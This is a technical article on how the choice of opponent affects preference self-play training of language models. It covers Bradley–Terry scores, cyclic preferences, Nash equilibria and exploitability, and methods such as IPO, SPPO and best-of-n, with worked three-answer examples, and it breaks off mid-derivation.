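# Opponent choice in preference self-play for language models

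## The preference game and the role of the opponent

Preference self-play methods train a language model on comparisons between answers. The model writes an answer to a prompt, an opponent writes a rival answer, and a judge picks the better one. Training then makes answers like the winners more probable. The opponent may be the current model, an earlier version of it, a fixed copy of the starting model, a blend of these, or a group of models. These methods grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the main way of fitting language models to human preferences.

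### Policies, comparisons and scores

A language model assigns a probability π(y | x) to every possible answer y to a prompt x. In reinforcement learning, π is called a policy. Preference training usually starts from a reference model, μ, which has already been trained on example answers (supervised fine-tuning).

In preference self-play, a judge (a person, a crowd or another language model) compares two answers to the same prompt and picks one. The preference function P(y ≻ y′ | x) is the probability that the judge picks answer y over y′ for prompt x. By definition, P(y ≻ y′ | x) + P(y′ ≻ y | x) = 1, so an answer compared with itself gets 1/2.

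Standard RLHF compresses these comparisons into scores. It relies on the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which gives each answer a single number r(y) and lets the probability of preference depend only on the difference between two numbers:

$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y) - r(y'))}}$$

A reward model learns a score for each response, much as a chess rating system gives each player a rating. Reinforcement learning then trains the policy to increase its average score, minus a penalty for drifting from the reference model.

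If Bradley–Terry holds, the opponent matters rather little, because the highest-scoring answer has the best chance against every rival answer and therefore against every opponent. The opponent still matters somewhat once anything restricts the policy. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three answers whose scores are 0, log 9 and log 2, and a rule that the policy must give the first answer twice as often as the second. Mixing the first two answers two to one yields the highest average score (0.73, against 0.69 for the third answer). Yet always giving the third answer beats that mixture with probability 50/99, just over half. A penalty for drifting is a softer version of such a rule.

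### A cycle of three answers

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C. A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with probability 0.9. No scores can fit these preferences, because they would have to satisfy r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A). Preferences with such a cycle are intransitive. The reference model answers A with probability 0.6, B with 0.3 and C with 0.1.

Always answering C wins against this reference model with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.62, compared with 0.58 for always answering A and 0.30 for always answering B.

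A trainer can still fit Bradley–Terry scores to such data. Munos and colleagues prove that the best-fitting scores reproduce each answer's win rate against the policy that generated the comparisons. If the reference model wrote both answers in every pair, C gets the top score, and RLHF with a weak penalty would push the policy towards C, even though B beats C nine times in ten. B would get the top score instead if the comparisons came from a policy that mostly answers C. So ordinary RLHF also has an opponent, the policy that wrote the answers in its comparison data.

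*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) shows that, without ties, a set of scores can match the majority's choice in every pair of answers if and only if those choices contain no cycle, and that any cycle of more than three answers contains a cycle of three. Three answers are therefore enough to study the problem.

### How consistent people make an inconsistent group

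A group's preferences can cycle even when each member ranks the answers consistently. In Condorcet's paradox, which Liu and colleagues use as their starting point, a third of the population ranks the answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the last third C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

Two thirds is also the highest probability that each preference in an evenly balanced cycle can have if everyone in the group has a strict ranking. Each person can agree with at most two of the three statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so the three probabilities add up to at most 2. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2026) uses the equivalent condition that P(A ≻ B) + P(B ≻ C) − P(A ≻ C) cannot exceed 1 for any mixture of consistent rankings. In the example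 above, this expression equals 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.1 = 1.7, so the cycle requires a judge whose own choices are cyclic.

Preferences can form a cycle when a judge compares each pair of answers on a different quality. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) constructs artificial cycles this way from UltraFeedback, a dataset that rates answers separately for qualities such as helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness. In each cycle, answer A beats B on one quality, B beats C on another, and C beats A on a third.

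How often do real judges behave like this? In people and animals, according to *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals*, violations of transitivity are relatively scarce. Language models used as judges are less tidy:

- On long-form answers, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports violation rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5.
- Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that GPT-4-Turbo was intransitive on about 4% to 8% of instructions, most often when the three models under comparison were of similar quality. For the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo the figure was above 20%. Part of the effect came from the order in which the judge saw the answers.
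- Song and colleagues asked 20 language models to choose between gambles, and 330 of 6,000 triples formed a cycle.

Random noise around one true ranking could produce some of these cycles, but it does not seem to produce all of them. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested that explanation, controlling for prompts, answer order and labels, and still found significant intransitivity in every combination of model and dataset.

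Preferences look much more orderly when averaged over many prompts. Xu and colleagues compared 20 models and found no cycle once the judge had seen each pair in both orders. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) finds that GPT-4 beat every other selected model in human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the answers of two models, although stricter assumptions about the ordering failed. These results are only partly reassuring because a language model learns a separate distribution over answers for each prompt, so a cycle on one prompt can affect training even if it disappears from the average.

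Liu and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that a cycle is almost certain when at least three people rank a large number of answers, each drawing a ranking at random from the Luce model, in which better answers tend to come out higher. This is weaker evidence about large populations than it looks, because the cycles come from the small size of the panel. Under the Luce model, the chance that a random person ranks one answer above another follows the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, so for any fixed set of answers of unequal quality, the cycles disappear as the panel grows.

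### The game, its equilibrium and exploitability

To compare whole policies, average the preference function over prompts (drawn from a distribution ρ) and over both policies' answers. This is the win rate:

$$P(\pi \succ \pi') = \sum_{x} \rho(x) \sum_{y,\, y'} \pi(y \mid x)\, \pi'(y' \mid x)\, P(y \succ y' \mid x)$$

Policies can beat one another in a cycle even when the judge ranks individual answers consistently. Munos and colleagues adapt a dice puzzle to show this. Suppose the answers are the numbers 1 to 9 and the judge always prefers the higher one. One policy picks evenly from 2, 4 and 9, a second from 1, 6 and 8, and a third from 3, 5 and 7. The first beats the second, the second beats the third and the third beats the first, each with probability 5/9. The cycle is harmless here because a policy that always answers 9 beats all three.

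Treat the win rate as the payoff of a game. One player chooses π and receives P(π ≻ π′); the other chooses π′ and receives P(π′ ≻ π). The payoffs always add up to 1, so the game is constant-sum, and whatever one side gains the other loses. A Nash equilibrium of this game is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

In the three-answer example, the equilibrium gives each answer a third of the time, so any reply wins exactly half its comparisons against it. Liu and colleagues prove that, ties aside, the equilibrium is a single answer if and only if one answer beats all the others. In their example, three answers form a cycle and a fourth beats each of them by one to three percentage points. The equilibrium always gives the fourth answer, and the cycle doesn't affect it.

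Exploitability measures how far a policy falls short of this standard. It is the highest win rate that any policy can reach against the given one, minus one half:

$$\text{exploitability}(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} P(\pi' \succ \pi) - \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The policy that reaches the maximum is the best response. Because the win rate is an average over the challenger's answers, the challenger can always reach the maximum by giving a single best answer to each prompt. Against the reference model in the example, that answer is C, with a win rate of 0.62, so the reference model's exploitability is 0.12. A policy that always answers C is much more exploitable, at 0.4, because it loses to B nine times in ten. With real language models, experimenters have to estimate the maximum because they can't search all possible answers.

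Most methods add a penalty that keeps the policy near a trusted model, partly because a learned judge is most accurate on the kind of answers it trained on. The usual penalty is the KL divergence. KL(π, μ) is the average of log(π(y | x)/μ(y | x)) over the policy's own answers, and it is zero when the two models agree. With a penalty of strength τ on both players, the payoff becomes

$$P_\tau(\pi \succ \pi') = P(\pi \succ \pi') - \tau\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi, \mu) + \tau\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi', \mu)$$

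Munos and colleagues prove that this regularised game has exactly one equilibrium. The penalty changes which replies are worthwhile. Always answering C has a high KL divergence, log(1/0.1) ≈ 2.30, because the reference model rarely gives that answer. At τ = 0.1, the penalty reduces the payoff from always answering C against the reference model from 0.62 to 0.39. Always answering A has a KL divergence of only 0.51, and its payoff after the penalty is 0.53. As τ grows, the equilibrium moves from the even mixture towards the reference model.

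Theoretical papers often report a duality gap instead of exploitability. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the best payoff available against π minus the worst payoff π can receive. Because the game is symmetric, this gap is twice the exploitability, with penalties counted.

A self-play method can have a weaker or a stronger guarantee of reaching the equilibrium. The weaker is average-iterate convergence, in which the average of all the policies produced in training approaches the equilibrium. The stronger is last-iterate convergence, in which the final policy does. The difference can be large. If training cycled from always A to always C to always B, each policy would have an exploitability of 0.4, but their average, the even mixture, would have none. To use the average, a developer would have to store every past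 policy and pick one at random for each answer, which takes a lot of storage with language models. In practice, developers keep one checkpoint. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, point out that the convergence guarantee of Direct Nash Optimization, a self-play method, covers the uniform mixture of policies, while its practical version selects a single one.

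### Where the opponent enters the update

Munos and colleagues give a training step that works for any opponent. Draw a prompt x. Sample an answer y from the policy and a rival answer y′ from the opponent π′. Ask the judge for P(y ≻ y′ | x). Then change the policy's parameters θ in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \left( P(y \succ y' \mid x) - \tfrac{1}{2} - \tau \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)} \right)$$

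The factor in front of the bracket is the direction that makes y more probable. The bracket sets the size of the step along this direction, and a negative value reverses the step. The first part of the bracket is positive when y is more likely to win than to lose. Subtracting 1/2 reduces the noise without changing the average direction. The last part lowers the bracket's value when the policy already produces y more often than μ does.

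The opponent appears only as the distribution that supplies y′. The opponent's KL penalty drops out because the step treats the opponent as fixed. This holds even when the opponent is the current policy. In *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024) sample y′ from the current policy and block the gradient through that copy of the policy.

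Changing the opponent's distribution is enough to reverse the conclusion. The table gives the average value of P(y ≻ y′) − 1/2 for each answer in the example, first against the reference model and then against a policy that has come to answer C nine times in ten. It omits the KL term.

| Answer | Opponent: reference model (A 0.6, B 0.3, C 0.1) | Opponent: policy that has moved to C (A 0.05, B 0.05, C 0.9) |
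|---|---|---|
| A | +0.08 | −0.34 |
| B | −0.20 | +0.34 |
| C | +0.12 | 0.00 |

C remains the best answer against the reference model however often the policy gives it, but against the policy's own current answers, C brings no further gain and B becomes the answer to learn. If training starts from the reference model, the two opponents are identical at the first step, and so is any blend of them, including the geometric mixture used by the Nash-MD algorithm. They differ only as the policy changes.

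### Four roles that one model can fill

Papers often use the word "reference" for several things at once. Four roles need separate names:

- The **opponent** supplies the answers against which the judge compares the policy's answers.
- The **anchor** is the model towards which the penalty pulls the policy.
- The **source of training answers** writes the answers whose probabilities the update raises or lowers.
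- The **evaluation baseline** is the model against which experimenters measure the final win rate.

The summarisation experiment by Munos and colleagues shows how far the roles can overlap. One supervised fine-tuned model is the starting point and the anchor for every run, the opponent in the best-response run, and one of the models in the final comparison. Calandriello and colleagues keep two of the roles apart in their notation. Their objective has one policy that generates the rival answers and another that serves as anchor, and against a fixed opponent the penalised best response then has a closed formula. (They write μ for the first of these, where Munos and colleagues use μ for the anchor.)

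Other methods separate the roles in practice. *RSPO* (Tang, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) keeps the current policy as opponent and adds a separate penalty for moving away from the reference model. DNO-Prct, the practical version of Direct Nash Optimization that Tsai and colleagues tested, resets the anchor to the current policy at each iteration and adds answers from a stronger teacher model to the training data. It uses an annotator's ratings in place of win rates against the current policy.

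| Experiment | Opponent | Anchor | Source of training answers | Evaluation baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-response run on summaries | Fine-tuned starting model | Fine-tuned starting model | Current policy | All other models, including the starting model |
| RSPO | Current policy | Reference model | Current policy | GPT-4 Turbo, on AlpacaEval 2 |
| DNO-Prct, main runs | Current policy, through ratings | Current policy, reset each iteration | Current policy, GPT-4o, replayed earlier pairs | GPT-4o, on AlpacaEval 2 |

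The source of training answers can matter a great deal even when the opponent stays the same. When Tsai and colleagues removed the teacher's answers, removed the replayed pairs, or accepted only pairs in which the teacher's answer won, the final length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for the judge's bias toward longer answers, fell by 6 to 10 percentage points. Each result comes from a single run, and GPT-4o was both the teacher and the final judge, so the exact sizes may be unreliable.

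This role also matters for a theoretical reason, which is that a policy that trains only on its own samples may almost never produce good answers to which the reference model assigns low probability. Nan and colleagues construct games in which a standard self-play method needs a number of comparisons exponential in 1/τ before it makes real progress. Their remedy keeps the current policy as the opponent in the win-rate estimates, but builds each training pair from one answer by an earlier policy and one by an "explorer" policy chosen to expose poorly covered parts of the game.

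The evaluation baseline can change how models compare, even though it has no effect on training. Xu and colleagues found that the ranking of models on AlpacaEval, which compares each model with one fixed baseline, shifts when the baseline model changes. A weak baseline also makes differences between models look smaller. In the summarisation experiment by Munos and colleagues, every trained model beat the starting model in 94% to 99% of comparisons, whichever opponent it had trained against. Using the training opponent as the baseline is riskier still when preferences cycle. In the three-answer example, a policy that always answers C scores 0.62 against the reference model but 0.1 against a policy that always answers B.

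## The reference model as a fixed opponent

The simplest opponent is a model that never changes, usually the reference model. A developer trains the policy to beat a frozen copy of it, which produces a best response to that one opponent. This is a more modest aim than an equilibrium, because other opponents may still beat the policy.

### The best response and its formula

With a fixed opponent π′ and the reference model μ as anchor, the objective for each prompt is

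$$\max_{\pi} \; P(\pi \succ \pi') - \tau\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi, \mu)$$

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, proposed this objective and a method for optimising it, identity preference optimisation (IPO). (They write μ for the opponent and π_ref for the anchor.) *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) states the special case in which the reference model plays both roles. The solution has a closed form:

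$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \mu(y)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{P(y \succ \pi')}{\tau}\right)$$

Each answer keeps its probability under the reference model, multiplied by a factor that grows with its win rate against the opponent. The constant Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the maximum, rewrite the objective in terms of π\*:

$$P(\pi \succ \pi') - \tau\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi, \mu) = \tau \log Z - \tau\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi^*)$$

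The first term on the right doesn't depend on π, and the KL divergence is zero only when π equals π\*.

Because a win rate lies between 0 and 1, training can change the odds between two answers by a factor of at most e^(1/τ). Methods based on Bradley–Terry scores have no such limit. Azar and colleagues compare IPO with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits the Bradley–Terry model to comparisons without training a separate reward model. Suppose the reference model gives two answers equally often and the first always beats the second. Only an infinite score gap fits this preference, so DPO gives the first answer probability 1 however strong the penalty. IPO gives it a probability of 0.62 at τ = 1 and 0.99 at τ = 0.1. This matters in practice because every preference looks certain when a dataset compares each pair only once.

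### Learning from stored comparisons

IPO can learn this best response from a fixed dataset. The opponent writes both answers in each pair, so it is also the source of training answers. The judge marks a winner, y_w, and a loser, y_l, and training minimises the average of

$$\left( \log \frac{\pi(y_w)}{\mu(y_w)} - \log \frac{\pi(y_l)}{\mu(y_l)} - \frac{1}{2\tau} \right)^2$$

The target gap is 1/(2τ) for every pair, however much better the winner was. Win rates affect the fitted gap because the squared error is averaged over many comparisons. Suppose the opponent gives two answers equally often, and the first wins 80% of their comparisons. The target for the gap between them is then 1/(2τ) in four fifths of these comparisons and −1/(2τ) in one fifth, so the squared error is smallest at the average, 0.3/τ. The closed formula gives the same gap, since the two answers have win rates of 0.65 and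 0.35 against the opponent.

Azar and colleagues prove that the loss has a single minimum if the opponent and the anchor can produce the same set of answers. If the opponent never gives an answer that the anchor can give, the comparisons contain no information about that answer, and infinitely many policies fit the data equally well. The condition holds automatically when the reference model is both opponent and anchor, at least with unlimited data.

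### Why a fixed target makes training stable

As long as the opponent stays fixed, so does π\*. Training is then ordinary optimisation of a function with a single peak, and any increase in the objective brings the policy closer to π\* in KL divergence. If the opponent changes with the policy, π\* changes too. Calandriello and colleagues point out that offline IPO has a fixed data distribution and an explicit solution, whereas the solution of a game depends on itself. The IPO loss leads to an equilibrium when the current policy supplies the comparisons.

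Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, analyse what happens when a developer repeats IPO over many rounds. Let λ be the share of compared answers that come from the current policy instead of a fixed source, and let α measure how closely the anchor follows the current policy, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). They prove that the rounds converge to one policy whenever

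$$\alpha + \frac{\lambda}{2\tau} \left\| P - \tfrac{1}{2} \right\|_2 < 1$$

where the last factor measures how far the preferences are from even. With a fixed opponent, λ is 0 and the condition holds for any preferences, cyclic or not, unless the anchor follows the policy completely. Chen and colleagues also simulated the process on 118 cyclic sets of preferences constructed from human ratings. On average the policy's swings grew as λ/τ or α increased.

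Although the objective is stable in this way, training can still go wrong. Calandriello and colleagues warn that offline training may favour bad answers that the dataset doesn't cover. Sampling new answers from the policy avoids that problem but not all others. In *Preference learning made easy*, Zhang and Ranganath (2025) trained Pythia-2.8b, a small open language model, to beat its own starting version, using fresh samples from both. They varied the penalty, how they estimated preferences and the form of the objective, and the final win rates against the starting model ranged from 34% to 70%.

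The exact solution can't have a win rate below 50%, because staying at the reference model gives 50% with no penalty. Yet one run that used the objective above, with the same judge in training and evaluation, ended at 45%. The training loss predicted the final win rate much better than any of the design choices did, so these failures seem to come from the optimiser rather than the target.

### More wins and more exploitability

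In the three-answer cycle from the previous section, if there is no penalty, the best response to the reference model is always to answer C. This raises the win rate against the reference model from 0.50 to 0.62, but it also raises exploitability from 0.12 to 0.40, because B beats C nine times in ten.

A penalty makes the path to C less direct. The table applies the closed formula at several strengths, with exploitability measured without penalties.

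| Penalty strength τ | A | B | C | Win rate against the reference model | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (reference model) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| 0.1 | 0.78 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.58 | 0.30 |
| 0.02 | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.40 |

At τ = 0.1 the policy moves mainly towards A, which is already common in the reference model and does well against it, and C becomes the reply that exploits the policy. At τ = 0.02 the policy mixes A and C, which makes it harder to exploit. At lower values it is mostly C, and B exploits it. The win rate against the reference model increases all the way down the table, so a developer who watched only the win rate would see steady progress, even though exploitability rises, falls and rises again.

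### Does the opponent matter without cycles?

The example depends largely on its cycle. Under Bradley–Terry preferences, which have no cycles, the answers to a prompt rank in order of their scores against every opponent, so the best response without a penalty is always the top-scoring answer. Zhang and Ranganath prove that this also holds when the objective uses any increasing function of the preference probability.

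Chen and colleagues show that the ranking is the same for every opponent under a weaker condition, strong transitivity. This condition requires an order of the answers such that whenever y₁ comes before y₂ and y₂ before y₃, y₁ beats y₃ at least as often as y₁ beats y₂ and at least as often as y₂ beats y₃. Preferences can fail this condition without containing a cycle.

Suppose answer D beats both E and F 60% of the time, and E beats F 90% of the time. D is the best answer and there is no cycle. But against a reference model that answers F with probability 0.8, and D and E with probability 0.1 each, D has a win rate of 0.59 and E has a win rate of 0.81. The best response to this opponent is always to answer E, even though E loses to D, because E is better at beating the poor answer that the reference model usually gives. Chen and colleagues prove that for any number of answers above two, there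 are preferences without cycles for which a suitable opponent can put the best answer in any position except last when answers are ranked by win rate.

So the objection applies to fewer cases than it seems to. Real preferences may well fall between Bradley–Terry and a cycle, as the Chatbot Arena votes in the previous section did.

A better choice of opponent solves the problem in the D, E, F example. If the opponent always answers D, then D scores 0.5 and every other answer scores less. This works whenever one answer beats all the others, but the developer would have to know that answer in advance. Chen and colleagues prove that no single fixed distribution of opponents ranks the best answer first for all possible preferences. They suggest giving more weight to answers that the judge tends to prefer, which is one reason to use a stronger external model as a fixed opponent.

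### What still changes under Bradley–Terry

The penalised solution depends on the opponent even when every opponent ranks the answers alike, because it depends on the size of the difference between the answers' win rates. The table considers two answers, with scores 1 and 2, and an opponent whose answers always have the same score. The last column shows how much training at τ = 0.1 multiplies the odds in favour of the better answer.

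| Opponent's score | Win rate of the answer with score 1 | Win rate of the answer with score 2 | Change in odds at τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.982 | 0.993 | × 1.1 |
| 0 | 0.731 | 0.881 | × 4.5 |
| 1.5 | 0.378 | 0.622 | × 11.6 |
| 6 | 0.007 | 0.018 | × 1.1 |

An opponent similar in quality to the two answers separates them best. A much weaker or stronger opponent hardly separates them, because both answers nearly always win or nearly always lose.

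Chen and colleagues prove that moving the comparisons towards higher-ranked answers widens the gap between two answers if the better one's advantage is at least as large against top-ranked rivals as it is on average. The condition holds among the best answers when a few good ones score much higher than the many poor ones. It fails for the pair in the table when the opponent's score is 6. A wider gap also makes the policy's answers less diverse, so it isn't always desirable.

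The opponent can even change the unpenalised optimum if the policy can't choose its answers freely. In the restricted example from Munos and colleagues in the previous section, where the judge's preferences are exactly Bradley–Terry, the best response is either the two-to-one mixture of the first two answers or always the third. Against an opponent that always gives the first answer, the third answer does better, winning 0.67 of the time compared with 0.63 for the mixture. Against an opponent that always gives the second answer, the mixture does better, winning 0.23 of the time compared with 0.18 for the third answer.

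Weaker versions of such restrictions apply to language models. One set of parameters produces the answers to all prompts, so improving the answers to one prompt may worsen the answers to another. The opponent affects how much each prompt counts, and prompts on which the policy already wins almost every comparison count for very little.

### A reference model that is too easy to beat

The same flattening weakens the training signal over time. Under Bradley–Terry, the slope of the win probability with respect to the score gap is p(1 − p), where p is the win probability. The slope is 0.25 when the scores are equal and about 0.018 at a gap of 4, where the policy wins 98.2% of comparisons. At that gap, a small improvement in an answer raises its win rate about one-fourteenth as much as it did at the start.

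If the judge returns only a winner, not a probability, the developer also needs about 14 times as many comparisons to detect that improvement. The KL penalty stays as strong as before. Training against a fixed opponent can therefore stall while the policy still has room to improve.

Win rates this high occurred in the summarisation experiment by Munos and colleagues, where the model trained against the starting model lost to all the other trained models. Saturation could explain part of this result, but the experiment didn't isolate its effect.

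### Beating the reference model as a goal in itself

A developer may care about the win rate over the reference model for its own sake. If the reference model is the one already in use, the win rate measures how often people would prefer the replacement. It is also a fixed scale for comparing training runs.

Zhang and Ranganath offer a more principled argument. They require a measure of quality to meet two conditions:

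- When there is only one prompt and each model always gives the same answer, the measure must increase with the probability that the judge prefers the policy's answer.
- When prompts or answers vary, the measure must average over them in proportion to how often they occur.

They prove that only a win rate against a chosen opponent meets both conditions, possibly after an increasing transformation of the preference probability. This is a good argument against judging models by training loss or by accuracy at ranking stored pairs, but a weaker one for using the reference model, since the theorem applies to any opponent the user chooses. Exploitability fails the second condition because it takes the worst case over opponents instead of an average over a chosen one. Someone who worries about unknown opponents could reasonably reject that condition.

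If the goal is a high win rate over the reference model, best-of-n is a simple alternative to training. It draws n answers from the reference model, scores them with a reward model and keeps the best one. Compared with one more answer from the reference model, the kept answer wins with probability n/(n + 1), because each of the n + 1 answers is equally likely to have the highest score. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows that this figure is in general an upper bound. Ties lower the win rate. For example, if the reference model has only two equally likely answers of different quality, best-of-n cannot win more than 75% of the time when a tie counts as half a win.

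Under this bound, picking the best of four samples can give a win rate of up to 80%, and the best of 49 up to 98%, without any training. The win rates of 94% to 99% over the starting model in the summarisation experiment correspond to picking the best of about 16 to 99 samples under ideal conditions. The trained model, however, needs only one sample per answer.

Best-of-n also stays close to the reference model. Beirami and colleagues prove that its KL divergence from the reference model is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, a formula that earlier papers treated as exact. This bound is 0.64 for n = 4 and 2.9 for n = 49. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves, in a simplified model of long answers, that best-of-n comes close to the best possible trade-off between reward and KL divergence. A trained policy with a lower win rate than best-of-n at the same KL divergence is probably poorly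 optimised.

The figure n/(n + 1) assumes that the judge always prefers the answer with the higher score. Zhang and Ranganath give a formula without this assumption for n = 2, where the judge itself picks the better of two answers from the reference model. The win rate of the chosen answers is 1/2 plus twice the variance of P(y ≻ μ) across the reference model's answers. This is 2/3 for a perfectly consistent judge with no ties, but only 0.53 in the three-answer example.

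Best-of-n has the same weakness as the fixed-opponent objective. If the score in that example is the win rate against the reference model, increasing n brings the policy closer to always choosing C, which loses to B nine times in ten.

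## The current policy as its own opponent

In self-play, the opponent is the policy itself, so an answer loses its advantage as the policy learns to give it more often. Because the opponent changes during training, the policy can reach an equilibrium, but in the three-answer example it can also cycle from C to B to A and back to C.

### Both answers from one policy

In self-play, both answers to a prompt come from the current policy, and training changes the policy's parameters θ in the direction

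$$\nabla_\theta \Big[ P\big(\pi_\theta \succ \mathrm{sg}(\pi_\theta)\big) - \tau\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta, \mu) \Big]$$

Here sg marks a stop-gradient, so the gradient calculation treats the opponent as a constant even though it is a copy of the policy. A policy always wins exactly half its comparisons with itself, so if the gradient also passed through the opponent, the win-rate term would contribute nothing and the penalty would pull the policy back to the reference model. For the same reason, a developer can't track progress by the win rate against the current opponent.

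Methods differ in how long they keep the same opponent. Online IPO, from Calandriello and colleagues, refreshes it at every step, drawing two new answers per prompt from the current policy for each batch. SPPO, introduced in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024), freezes a copy of the policy for a whole round. The frozen copy answers about 20,000 prompts, a judge compares the answers, and the policy trains on the results before a new copy replaces the old one.

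Within a round, the opponent is fixed and training is as stable as in the previous section, but it can become unstable between rounds. Suppose that each round of the three-answer example continues until the policy is the exact best response to the frozen copy, with a penalty of τ = 0.1 for moving away from the reference model. The table shows exploitability without penalties.

| Round | A | B | C | Exploitability |
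|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start (reference model) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.89 | 0.31 |

The policy keeps cycling even though the penalty pulls it towards the reference model. The equilibrium for this penalty gives A 46% of the time, B 21% and C 33%, and has an exploitability of only 0.10, but the policy never settles there when each round runs to completion. It does settle if the penalty is strong enough, and by the condition from *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* in the previous section, any τ above 0.35 is enough in this example. The alternative is to stop each round well short of the best response.

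### Multiplicative weights and SPPO

SPPO builds on an old rule for playing games in short steps, the multiplicative-weights update:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) = \frac{1}{Z_t}\, \pi_t(y)\, \exp\big(\eta\, P(y \succ \pi_t)\big)$$

This is the best-response formula from the previous section with the old policy as both opponent and anchor, and 1/η as the penalty strength. A small step size η therefore keeps each new policy close to the last one.

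A language model can't apply the formula directly, because Z_t is a sum over all possible answers. SPPO approximates the update as follows:

1. The frozen policy π_t writes K answers to each prompt.
2. The judge compares every pair. An answer's estimated win rate, P̂, is its average probability of winning against the K answers, including itself.
3. The policy trains to minimise the average of

$$\left( \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_t(y)} - \eta \left( \hat P(y \succ \pi_t) - \tfrac{1}{2} \right) \right)^2$$

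The ½ replaces (log Z_t)/η, which takes a lot of computation to estimate. Wu and colleagues justify this by considering a judge whose choice in each pair is a coin toss. Every answer then has the same average win rate, so the replacement is exact only when there is nothing to learn. But the error is small for short steps. In the three-answer example with η = 1, log Z_t starts at 0.508 rather than 0.5.

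Comparing an answer with itself pulls its estimated win rate towards ½. With K = 5, an answer that beats all four others gets 0.9, and with K = 2, the winner gets at most 0.75. This bias seems to do little harm. After three rounds of training Mistral-7B, a small open model, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 28.5% with K = 5 and 28.3% with K = 2. In both cases the policy trained on the best and worst of five answers, so only the estimated win rates differed.

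The experiments used η = 1000. Taken literally, this value would require an answer with an estimated win rate of 0.9 to become e^400 times as probable, which is impossible unless its initial probability was extremely small. Wu and colleagues also start each new round with the model from the first pass through the previous round's prompts. So in practice, η probably acts more as a scale on the gradient, and each round moves the model only part of the way towards a very distant target.

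### Why one player is enough

A common way to solve a two-player game is to train two policies against each other, which is often unstable and requires memory for both. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that training one policy is enough to solve a preference game, and they call the resulting method SPO. If two copies of a policy start identical and follow the same rule, they receive the same feedback and stay identical, so the second copy is redundant.

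The training rule has to be a no-regret rule, which means that over many rounds its average payoff comes close to that of the best single policy, chosen with hindsight, against the same opponents. Multiplicative weights has this property if the step size is suitable.

The guarantee follows quickly. Against itself, the policy earns exactly ½ in every round. No fixed policy π can therefore have averaged more than ½ + ε_T against the sequence of opponents π₁, …, π_T, where ε_T is the average regret and shrinks as T grows. But π's average win rate against this sequence is the same as its win rate against their average, π̄_T:

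$$P(\pi \succ \bar\pi_T) = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} P(\pi \succ \pi_t) \le \tfrac{1}{2} + \varepsilon_T$$

The average policy has an exploitability of at most ε_T. For SPPO, Wu and colleagues prove that this bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√T if the step size is also proportional to 1/√T and the policy can fit each update exactly. Swamy and colleagues obtain a faster rate of about 1/T when one policy beats all others by a clear margin.

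This argument does not bound the exploitability of π_T, the policy that a developer would normally keep. In their practical algorithms, Swamy and colleagues return the single policy that does best on validation data, and Wu and colleagues report one checkpoint per round, so neither group keeps the average policy.

### Why the last policy can cycle

In the three-answer example, one multiplicative-weights step with η = 1 changes the probabilities of A, B and C from 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 to about 0.64, 0.24 and 0.11. Exploitability rises from 0.12 to 0.16. Later steps may lower it again, but the policy never gets closer to the equilibrium in KL divergence. Let u be the equilibrium, which gives each answer a third of the time. Then

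$$\mathrm{KL}(u, \pi_{t+1}) - \mathrm{KL}(u, \pi_t) = \log Z_t - \eta\, P(u \succ \pi_t) = \log Z_t - \frac{\eta}{2}$$

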